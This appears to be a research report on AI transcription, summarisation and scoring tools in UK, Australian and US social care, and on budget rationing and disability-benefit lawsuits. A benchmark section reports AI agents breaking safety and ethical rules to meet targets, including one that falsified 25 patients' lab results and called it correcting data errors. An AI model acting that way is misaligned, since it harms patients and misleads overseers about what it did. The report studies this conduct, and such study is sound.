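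Councils give different reasons for buying similar tools. In January 2026, Wigan approved software for writing assessments and education plans "to enable productivity and support demand management", according to Open Council Network's *Deployment of Conversation to Assessment and Education Health and Care Plan Report* (2026). CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* transcribes a webinar in which Stephen Morgan, head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway, said that a tool called Magic Notes was "not a cost saving exercise". He wanted staff to spend more time with families, and said that some other areas had used the time saved to give social workers more cases.

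Worcestershire is consulting on removing 22 full-time posts in children's and adult social care as it faces a £98 million budget gap. Its social workers would use a transcription tool that might free 20–30% of their time, according to Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*. If each hour saved replaced an hour of a lost post, covering the 22 posts would take all the time saved by 73 to 110 social workers, leaving none of it for visiting families. The council's deputy leader says the aim is to transform services, not to remove staff, while the union Unison calls the posts "critical to safeguarding".

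Most published results are measures of time. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports that 20 staff in a pilot submitted assessments and reports 65% faster. The government is building its own tool, Local Transcribe, which it plans to introduce in housing services before extending it to social care. In *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), MHCLG, the ministry responsible for councils, promises continuous checks on accuracy, summary quality and bias. The ministry will judge whether the early version makes a difference by tracking measures that include time spent on notes and the size of backlogs.

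An adult social care pilot in Swindon cut the time for writing up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The assessment conversation also fell from 90 minutes to 30. Part of that drop could come from workers no longer pausing to take notes. Some staff in Dumfries and Galloway said manual recording had used up 30–40% of the time in some complex meetings. A saving of that size would only bring 90 minutes down to about an hour, so Swindon should check whether people still get to describe everything they need help with. At the new pace, a worker could complete 27 assessments in the time ten used to take, and managers will have to decide how many to ask for.

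### What social workers found in the drafts

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, published the most detailed account of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Most interviewees saved time, from half of their document-writing time to an occasional two or three minutes. Some said they could finally work normal hours, and many felt more attentive in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

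They also found serious errors in some drafts. One described suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the recorded conversation, and the social worker removed the passage before it reached the council's records. Others included the weather or a family's pets when the social worker needed a record of parents' arguments that were distressing a child.

Councils rely on staff to catch such errors, but some social workers spent about two minutes checking a draft and others took so long that they saved no time. None of those interviewed thought errors had got past their own checks, although some had seen possible AI errors in colleagues' records. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that evaluations tended to focus on efficiency because councils often bought the tools to cope with scarce resources. Some councils had carried out much broader evaluations, and others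 wanted to but could not afford them.

Parker, an associate director at the institute, argues that councils should protect the time saved so that staff can review drafts properly. One team leader had suggested that caseload targets might take up that time in future. Parker also accepts that, if the tools are used responsibly, their drafts may be as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's own notes. A fair evaluation would therefore compare both kinds of record with the original conversation.

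### Rickman's test of women's and men's records

A social worker can spot an invented suicide risk in a draft more easily than an understated need. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for understated needs using a London council's records of 617 older people. Social workers wrote these descriptions of each person's needs between 2010 and 2020.

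Rickman used a language model to make a second version of each text in which only the person's gender changed, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". He excluded texts that would not describe a comparable situation after the change, such as those about domestic violence, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. Four models then summarised both versions of the remaining 617 texts at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

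Google's Gemma, released in 2024, showed the largest differences. Its summaries used 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. They used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's included only "subsequent health complications". Meta's Llama 3, also from 2024, showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or word use, while two older models, BART and T5, showed some.

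Rickman also searched all the summaries for diagnoses absent from the original texts and found only 18. The differences in Gemma's summaries therefore came mainly from leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men. A reviewer who checked only whether each sentence was true would miss most of these differences.

The study did not measure whether anyone received less care. It used short texts from one council and small versions of models that are now old, so its percentages are a poor guide to the products that councils buy today. But two models released in the same year gave very different results on the same files, so a council has good reason to test the exact model it plans to use. If the summaries do make needs sound milder, spending could fall even though nobody decided to cut it.

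### Agents with a target to meet

Some suppliers offer help with sorting as well as writing. Invotra advertises an AI summary of every safeguarding referral, which the duty social worker would read before deciding whether the referral meets the threshold for action. The social worker still makes the decision, but the summary may determine which facts they notice first. In April 2026, London boroughs began exploring the use of AI agents in council services. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions, such as opening files and changing records. LOTI's *Agentic AI in Council Services* lists safeguarding referrals and changes to home care among the areas under study.

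*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do when a performance target conflicts with a safety, legal or ethical rule. It uses 40 simulated workplaces, 19 of them in health care, drug development or clinical trials. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualified. The agent changed the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting data errors.

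Each scenario came in two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only presented it as important. Four other language models judged whether the agent had intentionally broken the rules. The researchers released the benchmark in December 2025 and later updated it with models from 2026. In the updated version, the share of runs with a violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Nine of the 12 models had rates of at least 25%.

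Softer wording reduced violations but did not prevent them. When the two versions of each scenario were paired, 109 pairs had violations in both versions, 50 only in the version whose instructions demanded the result, and 30 only in the softer version. The setting also affected the violation rate. In two nearly identical tasks, the models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

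Newer models were not consistently safer than the versions they replaced. Of nine model families tested, violations fell in five and rose in four. Four of the families show how much the results varied:

| Model family | Earlier version | Violations | Later version | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 | 40.0% | 4.20 | 62.8% |
| GPT | 5.1 | 6.3% | 5.5 | 21.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 | 55.6% | 3.1 | 43.8% |
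| Claude Opus | 4.5 | 1.3% | 4.7 | 0.0% |

Only the increases for Grok and GPT were too large to put down to chance.

These simulations differ greatly from a deployed care system. The researchers deliberately left loopholes in some scenarios, let agents alter files and had no staff review the work. Li and colleagues say their benchmark cannot estimate how often violations happen in real use. A transcription tool that drafts notes for a social worker can do far less than these agents could. The trade body techUK also found little evidence of automated decisions in frontline children's social care. The results matter more for an agent that could close referrals or change their urgency, particularly if its instructions told it to clear a backlog.

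### A paired test for an agency

An agency can test whether cost affects its own tool by running the same case files with and without a cost instruction. Like the target-swap test, this changes only one thing.

1. Get the full instructions from the supplier, including any that staff cannot see, and note the exact version of the model. If the instructions already mention cost or demand, take that wording out for the comparison.
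2. Choose 200 closed cases and remove the names. Before anyone runs the tool, two experienced social workers should agree on a list of the needs in each file and decide whether it called for an urgent response.
3. Run every file with the cost-free instructions, then again with one added sentence, such as "The council is over budget and must manage demand." Run a third version with a harmless sentence of similar length, because any change in wording can affect the output.
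4. Repeat each version five times, since the same instructions can produce different drafts. Use the average number of needs and the most common urgency rating.
5. Ask reviewers who don't know which instructions produced each draft to count the needs it records.

In an invented example, the social workers list 1,000 needs across the 200 files.

| Instructions | Needs recorded | Files marked urgent |
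|---|---|---|
| No mention of cost | 920 | 60 |
| Harmless sentence added | 917 | 59 |
| Cost sentence added | 860 | 44 |

Adding the cost sentence removes 60 needs from the drafts, while adding the harmless one removes only three. One file records that a man with dementia has twice left the gas on. The draft written without the cost sentence includes this. In the draft written with it, he "needs some support in the kitchen", which is true but gives the person setting his budget no idea of the danger.

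To test whether the cost sentence changes urgency ratings, the auditor compares the two ratings for each file. Suppose 42 files are urgent in both versions, 18 only without the cost sentence, and two only with it. If the sentence had no effect, the 20 files whose ratings changed should split roughly evenly between the two directions. A split at least as uneven as 18 to two would happen by chance about four times in 10,000.

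The auditor then has to check whether the lower ratings were wrong. If the social workers had judged 13 of the 18 downgraded files urgent, the sentence about cost would have delayed help in 13 urgent cases and avoided an unnecessary rush in the other five. Managers might have a reason to accept that trade-off, but they should have to approve it as a policy, because an edit to the tool's instructions is easy to make and hard for anyone outside the project to notice.

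The agency should also test whether social workers restore what the drafts leave out when they have only their usual amount of time for checking. If they restore 20 of the 60 missing needs, the other 40 will be absent from the final records. The agency could then give staff more time, or require each draft to link its statements to the transcript and list anything left out.

Even if the cost sentence makes no difference, the drafts written with and without it may omit the same needs. In the example, the drafts without it miss 80 of the 1,000 needs. The auditor should check whose needs these are, and can use Rickman's method to look for differences between women and men. The agency should repeat the whole test whenever the supplier changes the model, since the new model may respond differently to the same instructions.

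## Stating the trade-off openly in the design

If an audit shows that a threshold follows the budget, or that one sentence about cost changes which needs a tool records, the agency can redesign the system so that an official has to make the trade-off deliberately and sign for it.

### Assess first, ration second

The clearest design splits the decision into two stages. An assessor first records what a person needs, or how much danger a child is in, without considering cost. A different official then decides what the agency will provide.

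Suppose a council assesses the 84-year-old widow who has fallen twice. She needs 14 hours of help a week, and the council can afford eight. If the council uses a single formula tuned to its budget, her file will record a need for eight hours, and the other six will not appear anywhere. Under the two-stage design, the file shows both figures, the reason for the gap and the name of the official who approved it. The council also adds her six hours to a published total of assessed but unmet need. English law similarly distinguishes an adult's needs from a council's budget.

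Australia's Support at Home program has this structure. After an older person receives a funding level, a separate system puts them in a queue by urgency. GEN Aged Care Data's *Support at Home Program* (2026) gives the position at the end of March 2026:

| Priority | People waiting | Estimated wait for funding |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 88 | Within 1 month |
| High | 1,637 | 1–2 months |
| Medium | 23,449 | 6–7 months |
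| Standard | 75,017 | 7–8 months |

The same report breaks the queue down by funding level, so anyone can estimate the cost of clearing it. At full subsidy, care for the 70,787 people waiting at the eight new levels would cost about A$2.5 billion a year. The actual cost would be lower, because some people decline an offer or spend only part of their funding.

Ministers cannot easily stop publishing these figures because the law requires quarterly reports on waiting times, as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Act 2024 wait times report* (2026) explains. A Senate committee used the department's figures in the Parliament of Australia's *Aged care service delivery* to call for more places and an eventual end to rationing.

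But a two-stage system can still hide rationing in its first stage. If the Inspector-General of Aged Care is right that the Australian assessment tool itself limits spending, some people join the queue at too low a level, and the published count understates the care they lack. The count also leaves out people who have not yet been assessed. The Senate committee put the number waiting for a place or an assessment at more than 200,000, about twice the official queue.

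Partial funding creates another gap. Someone assessed at level five who starts on the reduced 60% offer gets about A$23,800 a year, not much more than the full amount for level three. The Inspector-General of Aged Care wants the government to publish how many places are part-funded, how long people wait for the rest of their funding, and whether each "released" place is new or came from someone who left the program.

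Scotland counts both the people waiting for home care and the hours they are waiting for. On 8 September 2025, an estimated 3,135 people had been assessed and were waiting for 27,904 hours of care a week (Heaney, 2025). The number of people had barely changed in a year, but the hours had fallen by just over 8%, so the average person was waiting for about 8.9 hours instead of 9.7. Lighter needs or stricter assessments might explain the fall, so an auditor who sees one like it should check whether it followed a budget cut. Under the *Care Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, ministers must publish a ten-year projection of social care needs by the end of 2026, which will give the public a figure to compare with later budgets.

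The design needs some adjustment for child protection, where the service can itself do harm. The first stage should assess whether an investigation would do more good than harm, ignoring limits on staff time. In the invented county described earlier, investigating would do more good than harm at any risk above 8%, but staff could reach only families at 18% or more. The county should publish the number of families in between as its unmet need and offer them voluntary help, but a permanent list of their names would create a new record that could raise their risk scores in a later model.

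Staff may dislike an assessment that recommends help they cannot give. Saxena and colleagues note that algorithms that ignore scarce resources often frustrate child welfare workers. A second stage at least lets those workers record the shortage, so they no longer have to disguise it as a lower need.

### One score with published weights

An agency could instead combine both goals in one score and publish the weight it gives each. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, set out the method. They estimate two numbers for each person: *p*, what selecting that person does for the financial goal, and *w*, what it does for welfare. The policymaker chooses a weight, α, between 0 and 1, and selects everyone for whom:

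(1 − α) × *p* + α × *w* ≥ 0

The weight α ranges from 0, where only money counts, to 1, where only welfare counts. Trying every weight in between traces a curve of the best available results, along which improving one goal means giving up some of the other.

Suppose an agency counts money in units of $10,000, and safety in units of a ten-percentage-point drop in a person's chance of serious harm. Home visits for the widow cost $3,000 and lower her chance by ten points, so *p* is −0.3 and *w* is 1. She gets the visits if α is at least 0.23. Home nursing for the severely disabled girl described earlier costs $45,000 and might lower her chance by 60 points, so she gets it only if α is at least 0.43. If α is 0.3, the widow gets her visits but the girl is turned down. That weight amounts to spending up to about $43,000 to avoid one serious harm. The agency should publish this dollar figure along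 with the weight, because few people would guess it from "0.3".

The trade-off curve bends because the first gains towards either goal require giving up little of the other, while later gains require giving up more. Rolf and colleagues tested this on 39,817 YouTube videos, with user engagement as the financial goal and freedom from conspiracy theories as the measure of quality. Compared with the policy that maximised engagement, one that gave up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. At a weight of 0.8, a further 0.3% gain in quality required giving up 5.2% of engagement. If care services behave similarly, an agency that has considered only cost may be able to protect many more people for very little money.

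Poor predictions reduce what the agency can achieve. In a test on shellfish harvesting, the method still produced a useful curve with 33 training examples, but with 16 the welfare predictions were so bad that giving them any weight lowered welfare. Care agencies have good records of cost and poor records of harm, so they face this problem in predicting harm, which matters most. Rolf and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach leaves the difficult task of defining welfare to others.

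A single score is consistent and easy to audit, but a person who is refused a service can't tell from the total whether they were judged fairly safe or too expensive. The two-stage design keeps those reasons separate, so it is the better default where people have a right to an explanation. Published weights suit a large programme that offers everyone much the same service.

### A floor that no budget can lower

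Under either design, an agency can guarantee help to some people whatever the budget. In Australia, people with urgent priority always get full funding rather than the 60% offer, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home* (2025). Pennsylvania similarly requires counties to investigate alleged abuse and severe neglect, whatever the score.

A floor protects the girl whose care will never save money. It also stops managers from gradually trading away the most serious cases. But its value depends on who qualifies. Of the 79,145 places that Australia released in the first quarter of 2026, only 792 (1%) went to people in the urgent group. Officials under pressure could narrow the definition of "urgent" without changing the floor itself.

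If a council pays for 100 investigations and 120 children qualify under the floor, the manager must overspend or take staff from another service. The council should also write into the rule which of these the manager will do, and reserve the money in advance. Otherwise the extra investigations will use up the budget for early help, and more families will come to qualify for investigation.

### One thousand referrals and three budgets

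A council deciding how much to spend needs to see what each amount buys. In this example, a county receives 1,000 referrals a year, and 150 of the children will come to serious harm if nobody acts. An investigation costs $1,500. The shares of at-risk children reached come from a German model of long-term unemployment in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025). The example uses this model because its accuracy is typical of social predictions. A real county would use its own data.

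| Budget | Investigations | At-risk children reached | Missed cases | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 100 | 42 | 108 | 58 |
| $375,000 | 250 | 84 | 66 | 166 |
| $600,000 | 400 | 112 | 38 | 288 |

Each step up in the budget costs $225,000. The first step reaches 42 more children and puts 108 more families through a needless investigation. The second reaches only 28 more children and leads to 122 more needless investigations. If investigations prevent harm to half of the additional children reached, the cost per harm prevented rises from about $10,700 at the first step to $16,100 at the second. With figures for more budget levels, the county could plot missed cases against spending as a curve.

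The director of children's services might then sign a statement like this one:

> I approve 250 investigations for every 1,000 referrals, at a cost of $375,000. We expect to miss about 66 children who will come to serious harm, and to investigate about 166 families needlessly. With a further $225,000, we could reach about 28 of those children, but we would also carry out about 122 more needless investigations. I am not requesting it, because the council has decided to keep the women's refuge open. This approval ends on 30 June, or earlier if our capacity to investigate falls below 23% of referrals.

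The statement puts the rejected option beside the chosen one, so the director cannot later say that nobody knew about the trade-off. It should also give a range for the number of missed cases, because even if the risk estimates are right, chance alone could put that number anywhere from about 51 to 81. Someone has to check the forecast against hospital records, since the county doesn't see what happens to most children it screens out.

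Stating the trade-off openly may also reveal an inconsistency. The children added by the last $225,000 have an average risk of about 19%. Under the values in the earlier example, officials should investigate at any risk above 10%. A director who holds those values and still stops at 250 needs a reason such as the refuge, because wanting to spare families would not justify stopping there.

The expiry clause covers changes that nobody voted for. If referrals rise by a quarter and the budget stays the same, the county can investigate only 20% of them, and missed cases would rise from 66 to nearly 100. The clause should therefore require fresh approval when the share of referrals that staff can investigate changes, because a rule triggered only by budget cuts would not apply here.

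Repeated approvals can become a formality, and calls keep arriving while officials wait for a signature. The county could let a manager set a temporary threshold for 30 days, after which the director must sign a new statement. The time limit would keep the temporary threshold from becoming permanent policy.

### Better predictions or more places

The county could also spend the money on its model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two choices with what they call the prediction-access ratio:

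Ratio = extra at-risk people found by adding places ÷ extra at-risk people found by improving the model

They measure a model's quality by the share of the variation in people's outcomes that it explains. A model at 0% is no better than guessing the average for everyone, and a model at 100% predicts perfectly. Their main result is that improving prediction finds more at-risk people than adding places only when the model explains almost none of the variation or almost all of it. From 15% to 85%, adding a percentage point of places finds at least as many at-risk people as adding a percentage point of explained variation, provided the agency has no more places than people in need. The proof assumes that outcomes and errors follow a bell curve.

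The researchers checked the theory on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers, and the broad pattern matched. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed out of work. Using it to screen a tenth of jobseekers would find 28% of those at risk of long-term unemployment, and screening a quarter would find 56%. To find three-quarters, the agency would need to screen about 40% of jobseekers, although only about 15% were at risk.

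Costs can change which option is better. An agency should add places if the cost of adding them, divided by the cost of the better model, is less than the ratio. In the invented county, ten percentage points of extra capacity means 100 more investigations, or $150,000. Suppose the ratio is 1.5. If a model that explained ten percentage points more of the variation cost $200,000, the cost ratio would be 0.75 and the county should hire investigators. If that model cost $50,000, the cost ratio would be 3 and the county should buy it. The county should compare costs over several years, because it must pay investigators every year, while much of a model's cost comes at the start.

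The three-budget table shows how much capacity matters. With 100 investigations, even a perfect model would miss 50 of the 150 children, while the imperfect model with 400 investigations misses 38. But 288 of those 400 investigations are needless, and the perfect model would cause none. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that a false positive does no harm, which is reasonable for job advice and for help that a family can refuse. The assumption is wrong for investigations, so their result overstates the benefit of adding investigations.

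An agency may also be unable to buy a better model. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, used two common risk questionnaires to predict whether children would return to their parents. Their most accurate questionnaire-based model was right 86.4% of the time, mainly because most children did go home. It identified only 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not. The study covered a few hundred families at one agency, and models with far more data may do better, but it is a reason not to budget for accuracy that nobody has yet achieved.

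Some agencies could save money with a simpler model. With a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper, the share of at-risk people found in the German data fell by 1% to 8%. An agency could publish the whole tree, explain it to staff and spend the savings on places.

### Lawsuits, gaming and the price of safety

Lawyers will probably advise against much of this. A file showing that someone needs 14 hours of care and gets eight is useful evidence for anyone who sues, and a signed forecast of 66 missed cases would attract terrible publicity after a child's death. Some officials will respond to these risks by writing less down. But the widow lacks the same six hours whether or not her file records it, and if a council can defend its ration only by keeping it hidden, its case for the ration is weak. Legislators could help by protecting officials who make honest forecasts, while leaving families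 free to challenge the decision.

Publication can also encourage people to game the rules. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposed score for allocating donor kidneys that would have ranked patients by how many years a transplant would give them. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which would have weakened the incentive for patients to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed. In social care, an applicant who learns that forgetting medicines counts heavily may report forgetting them more often.

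Keeping the scoring rules secret gives limited protection against gaming. The foster care workers who raised children's scores to keep a placement intact had learned how the scoring worked by using it. As Wang and colleagues point out, gaming favours people with the access and knowledge to do it, and publishing the rules at least gives everyone else the same information. The agency can publish its goals, weights and floors and still check a random sample of answers against medical records or a home visit.

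A more serious objection is that nobody can decently state a weight on a child's safety. The number may shock parents, and officials who use it every day may stop being shocked by it. The signed statement avoids part of the problem, because it reports numbers of children and families instead of converting them into dollars. It can't avoid the trade-off, since any threshold implies one. A fairness rule can't avoid it either. Rolf and colleagues show that requiring equal selection rates for two groups has the same effect as adding weight for members of one group and subtracting it for the other. Stating the weight is still useful, because officials may discover that they can't defend the policy they were already running.

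### What affected families want to decide

Officials and statisticians set every weight and floor discussed so far. Rintoul reports that Australian health officials admitted they had not consulted anyone on the final version of the assessment algorithm.

*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* reports on seven workshops about whether predictive models should exist at all. The 35 participants had direct experience of the system, mostly as parents who had been through it or people who worked in it. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would improve outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Many had more basic complaints about the agencies. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and removed her child.

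Participants wanted families to have more control over policy, data and technology, and strict limits on each tool's use. The researchers suggest that a local law could provide such limits by requiring elected representatives to approve any new data system. Several participants would accept scores for allocating childcare, housing or money, but not for investigations or removals. Others feared that even an offer of help would bring more surveillance. Some wanted agencies to use the data to evaluate caseworkers, foster homes and services rather than families. One participant, who had grown up in foster care and now ran a private agency, said that six earlier cases against a family meant the system had failed to help it six times.

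They also questioned what the money was for. A caseworker in California said that a mother on welfare might receive $300 to $400 a month, while foster parents in her county got at least $1,000. In the three-budget example, a panel of parents might approve 250 investigations and ask the county to give the next $225,000 to 150 struggling families, $1,500 each. The table doesn't show whether that would prevent more harm than another 150 investigations, but officials who list only investigations as options will never consider giving the money to families.

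The 35 participants were recruited largely through existing contacts and do not represent everyone. The researchers reached few former foster children and excluded anyone under 18, and a child in danger may want something different from the parent under investigation. A county should therefore involve adults who grew up in care, as well as parents and frontline staff, before it chooses the training target, and pay them for their time. Their judgement would be particularly useful on how much harm a needless investigation does, because they have first-hand experience that the county's accountants lack.

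### Uses to refuse

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that agencies should presume a tool is illegitimate if it uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then makes a decision about that person. Australia's funding algorithm falls outside this category because it applies fixed rules, but Allegheny's hotline tool is one of their eight case studies.

"Against Predictive Optimization" identifies seven recurring flaws and finds at least partial evidence of every flaw in every case it examines. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the predicted outcome may differ from the agency's actual goal, and the training data may not match the people the agency now serves. Social outcomes are hard to predict, accuracy differs between groups, people change their behaviour to suit the score, and a proper route of appeal uses up much of the promised saving. Campaigners now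 usually have to prove harm after a system is launched. The paper concludes that the developer should instead have to answer each objection before launch, and it provides 27 questions to help test those answers.

Wang and colleagues call for stronger justification when a government makes the decision, the person has no alternative, the consequences are severe, and the system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A hotline score that can trigger an investigation meets all four conditions, while a score that decides which families are offered home visits meets fewer, since families can decline.

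The presumption rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which holds the data and the budget papers. But a list of flaws does not show that a tool does more harm than tired screeners would do without it. The later Colorado trial suggests that some scores can help staff protect children without investigating more families. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, so a county can rebut the presumption with evidence of this.

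Their alternatives include ending the scarcity, returning to simple priority categories, and holding a partial lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery would suit the home-visiting programme with 600 places. The county could give 300 places to the families at highest risk and fill the rest at random from the next 900 families. It would be admitting openly that the model cannot rank those 900 very well, and it could compare the winners with the others to find out whether the visits work. Nobody should draw lots to decide which families to investigate. If a county cannot show that its score improves on staff judgement in those decisions, and no official will accept responsibility in writing for the cases it expects to miss, it should not use the score.

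## Challenging a decision or the whole system

People can contest their own result or the rule that produced it. To contest a result, they ask the agency to look again, arguing for example that an assessor misheard an answer or that their own health has got worse. This is usually free and takes weeks or months. Contesting the rule means arguing that the formula, the threshold or the ban on overrides is unlawful for everybody it covers. This requires lawyers and expert witnesses, and often takes years.

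An appeal against a single decision seldom exposes a hidden conflict between protecting people and controlling costs, because the reviewer normally accepts the rule and checks only whether staff applied it correctly. Appeals also put little financial pressure on the agency. For example, a council that cuts two hours of weekly care, at $25 an hour, from each of 1,000 people saves $2.6 million a year. If 50 of them appeal and half win, the council restores care worth $65,000 a year and keeps 97.5% of the saving.

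In child protection, complaints come mostly from parents who have been investigated. They can dispute what an investigator found but can rarely contest the score that led to the visit. When a county wrongly screens out a call, the child is often too young to complain and may not know that anyone called. An agency that judged its threshold by complaints would therefore hear about needless interventions far more often than about missed cases.

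Disabled people who receive home care through Medicaid in Idaho, West Virginia and Arkansas have brought some of the most thorough challenges to a rule.

### Idaho: a formula built on 733 records

Idaho gives each adult in its developmental disability programme a yearly budget, and the person's care plan has to fit within it. In July 2011 the state changed the weights, variables and starting figure in the software that calculates these budgets, and many budgets fell, according to a summary of the Ninth Circuit (2015) ruling in a lawsuit over the cuts. The state told people the new amount but not why it had dropped. In the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*, the plaintiffs alleged cuts of up to 42%. One plaintiff, K.W., was a 30-year-old man with severe epilepsy who needed someone with him day and night. Officials called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" and refused to disclose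 the formula, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the tool set budgets. An assessor filled in a six-page form on needs such as dressing, eating and nursing. The software started from a constant and adjusted it for each answer. For one woman, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach her final budget.

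The lawsuit forced the state to hand over the data behind these sums. The state's analysts had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others contained impossible entries, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The software could use only 733 records. Judge Lynn Winmill put the loss at 66%, a figure that leaves out the first 1,300 records discarded. Measured against the original 3,512, the loss was 79%.

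The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound formula. That might be true if the missing records resembled the others, but one region was substantially underrepresented. Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others that nobody had found.

The department's own staff estimated, without ever having counted, that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little, or roughly 360 to 540 of about 3,600 in the programme. They knew the tool needed recalculating every year but had not done it. Before the state abolished reconsideration, a stage in which staff reviewed the tool's figure, 62% of reviewed budgets went up. That is far above the 13% of reviews that led to a change in Australia, though neither figure is an error rate for a whole programme.

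With reconsideration gone, appeals could not make up for the tool's errors. A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. The manager did not have to give reasons for refusing, and hearing officers had no power to change a budget. The department also kept the assessor's scoring booklet out of hearings because a publisher owned the copyright, so nobody could prove that the assessor had added up the points wrongly. Nearly 39% of the people in the programme had no legal guardian to help them challenge a budget.

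The plaintiffs relied on due process, the constitutional rule that a state must follow a fair procedure before it takes away a benefit someone is entitled to. American judges weigh three things to decide what is fair: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to go wrong and how much a better one would help, and what the better one would cost the government. Winmill held in March 2016 that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. He ordered the state to plan regular tests of the tool, define "health and safety", give reasons, and find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut.

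The judge did not hold that the state had to spend more. He rejected the argument that Idaho must ignore its budget, and dismissed a claim that budget limits in themselves discriminated against the plaintiffs. The case also left the purpose of the 2011 changes unclear. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told Courthouse News he was uncertain whether the state had used the calculation to take money out of the programme.

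#### Ten years without a replacement

The two sides settled in 2016, and the state aimed to have a new tool within about two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the department chose an assessment called the SIS-A on the advice of a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers. In 2021 those lawyers asked to see its user's manual. The publisher refused, Winmill ruled that the manual had to be available in some cases, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho. Nobody seems to have anticipated this problem when choosing the tool, as the court acknowledged. Winmill had set a deadline of June 2022, and in March 2025 he found the department in contempt for missing it.

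By September 2025, Idaho had three candidate tools and planned to have disabled adults and parents rate them, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. In January 2026, the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* still described the department as having gone "back to square one".

The plaintiffs have nevertheless gained a great deal from the delay. Until a new tool is ready, each person keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The state can still save money by paying providers less. One option in the January 2026 paper would withdraw funding tied to the settlement. Together with an earlier cut, this would leave the rate paid to residential care providers 10% lower than in September 2025. If no provider will work for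 that rate, the protected budgets will be less useful to the people who have them.

### West Virginia: the same algorithm with a stricter override

West Virginia's contractor, APS Healthcare, had used a secret algorithm since about 2011 to set budgets for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. For three years the algorithm did limited damage because APS routinely approved care plans that cost more than it allowed. In September 2014, state officials found that the programme was overspending, told APS to stop approving these plans, and began requiring the state's approval for every request above the budget. As a result, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia's *T. et al v. Bowling et al* (2016), the number of people approved for extra funding fell by 76%, from 1,962 in 2014 to 466 in 2015.

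In 2014 the state shifted the balance between care and cost through the override rule, so an auditor who examined only the algorithm would have found nothing new. The state was fairly open about its reasons. According to The Dominion Post, it said it needed to stay within an $89 million budget and take some people off a waiting list of 1,100. The waiting list makes the decision harder to judge than a simple cut, because money saved on one disabled person might have paid for the care of another who had none.

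The people who lost funding could not find out why the algorithm had produced their figure. The state official in charge of the programme testified that she did not know which variables the algorithm used or how it weighted them. She also said that hearing officers had sided with the state in every appeal that financial year. In at least one case, an officer dismissed an appeal because the budget limit was a policy matter that the appeals board had no authority to change.

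In September 2016 Judge Thomas Johnston ordered the state to restore the 2014 budgets of the named plaintiffs whose funding had fallen. He found they were likely to win on due process because the calculation was hidden, which prevented anyone from challenging it effectively. He also quoted an appeals court's statement that a state may reduce such benefits but "may not do so for purely budgetary reasons". Of all the rulings in these three states, this one comes closest to addressing the conflict between protection and cost. The order was preliminary, though, and Johnston said he was not ruling on how much care the plaintiffs should get.

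#### What the published matrix still contains

The state replaced the algorithm with a table that anyone can read (described in the 2018 ruling *T. v. Bowling*). Each person starts with a budget range based on their living arrangement, such as $38,283 to $44,231 for an adult living with family. The state then adds fixed sums for serious behavioural problems and for difficulty with movement or personal care. If the budget is still too low, a panel of at least three people can approve more money to keep the person out of an institution.

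Because the table was published, Johnston could check the worked example that the state's lawyers gave the court. He noticed that they had used the wrong addition and come out $1,319 too low, a mistake he could not have caught in the old algorithm.

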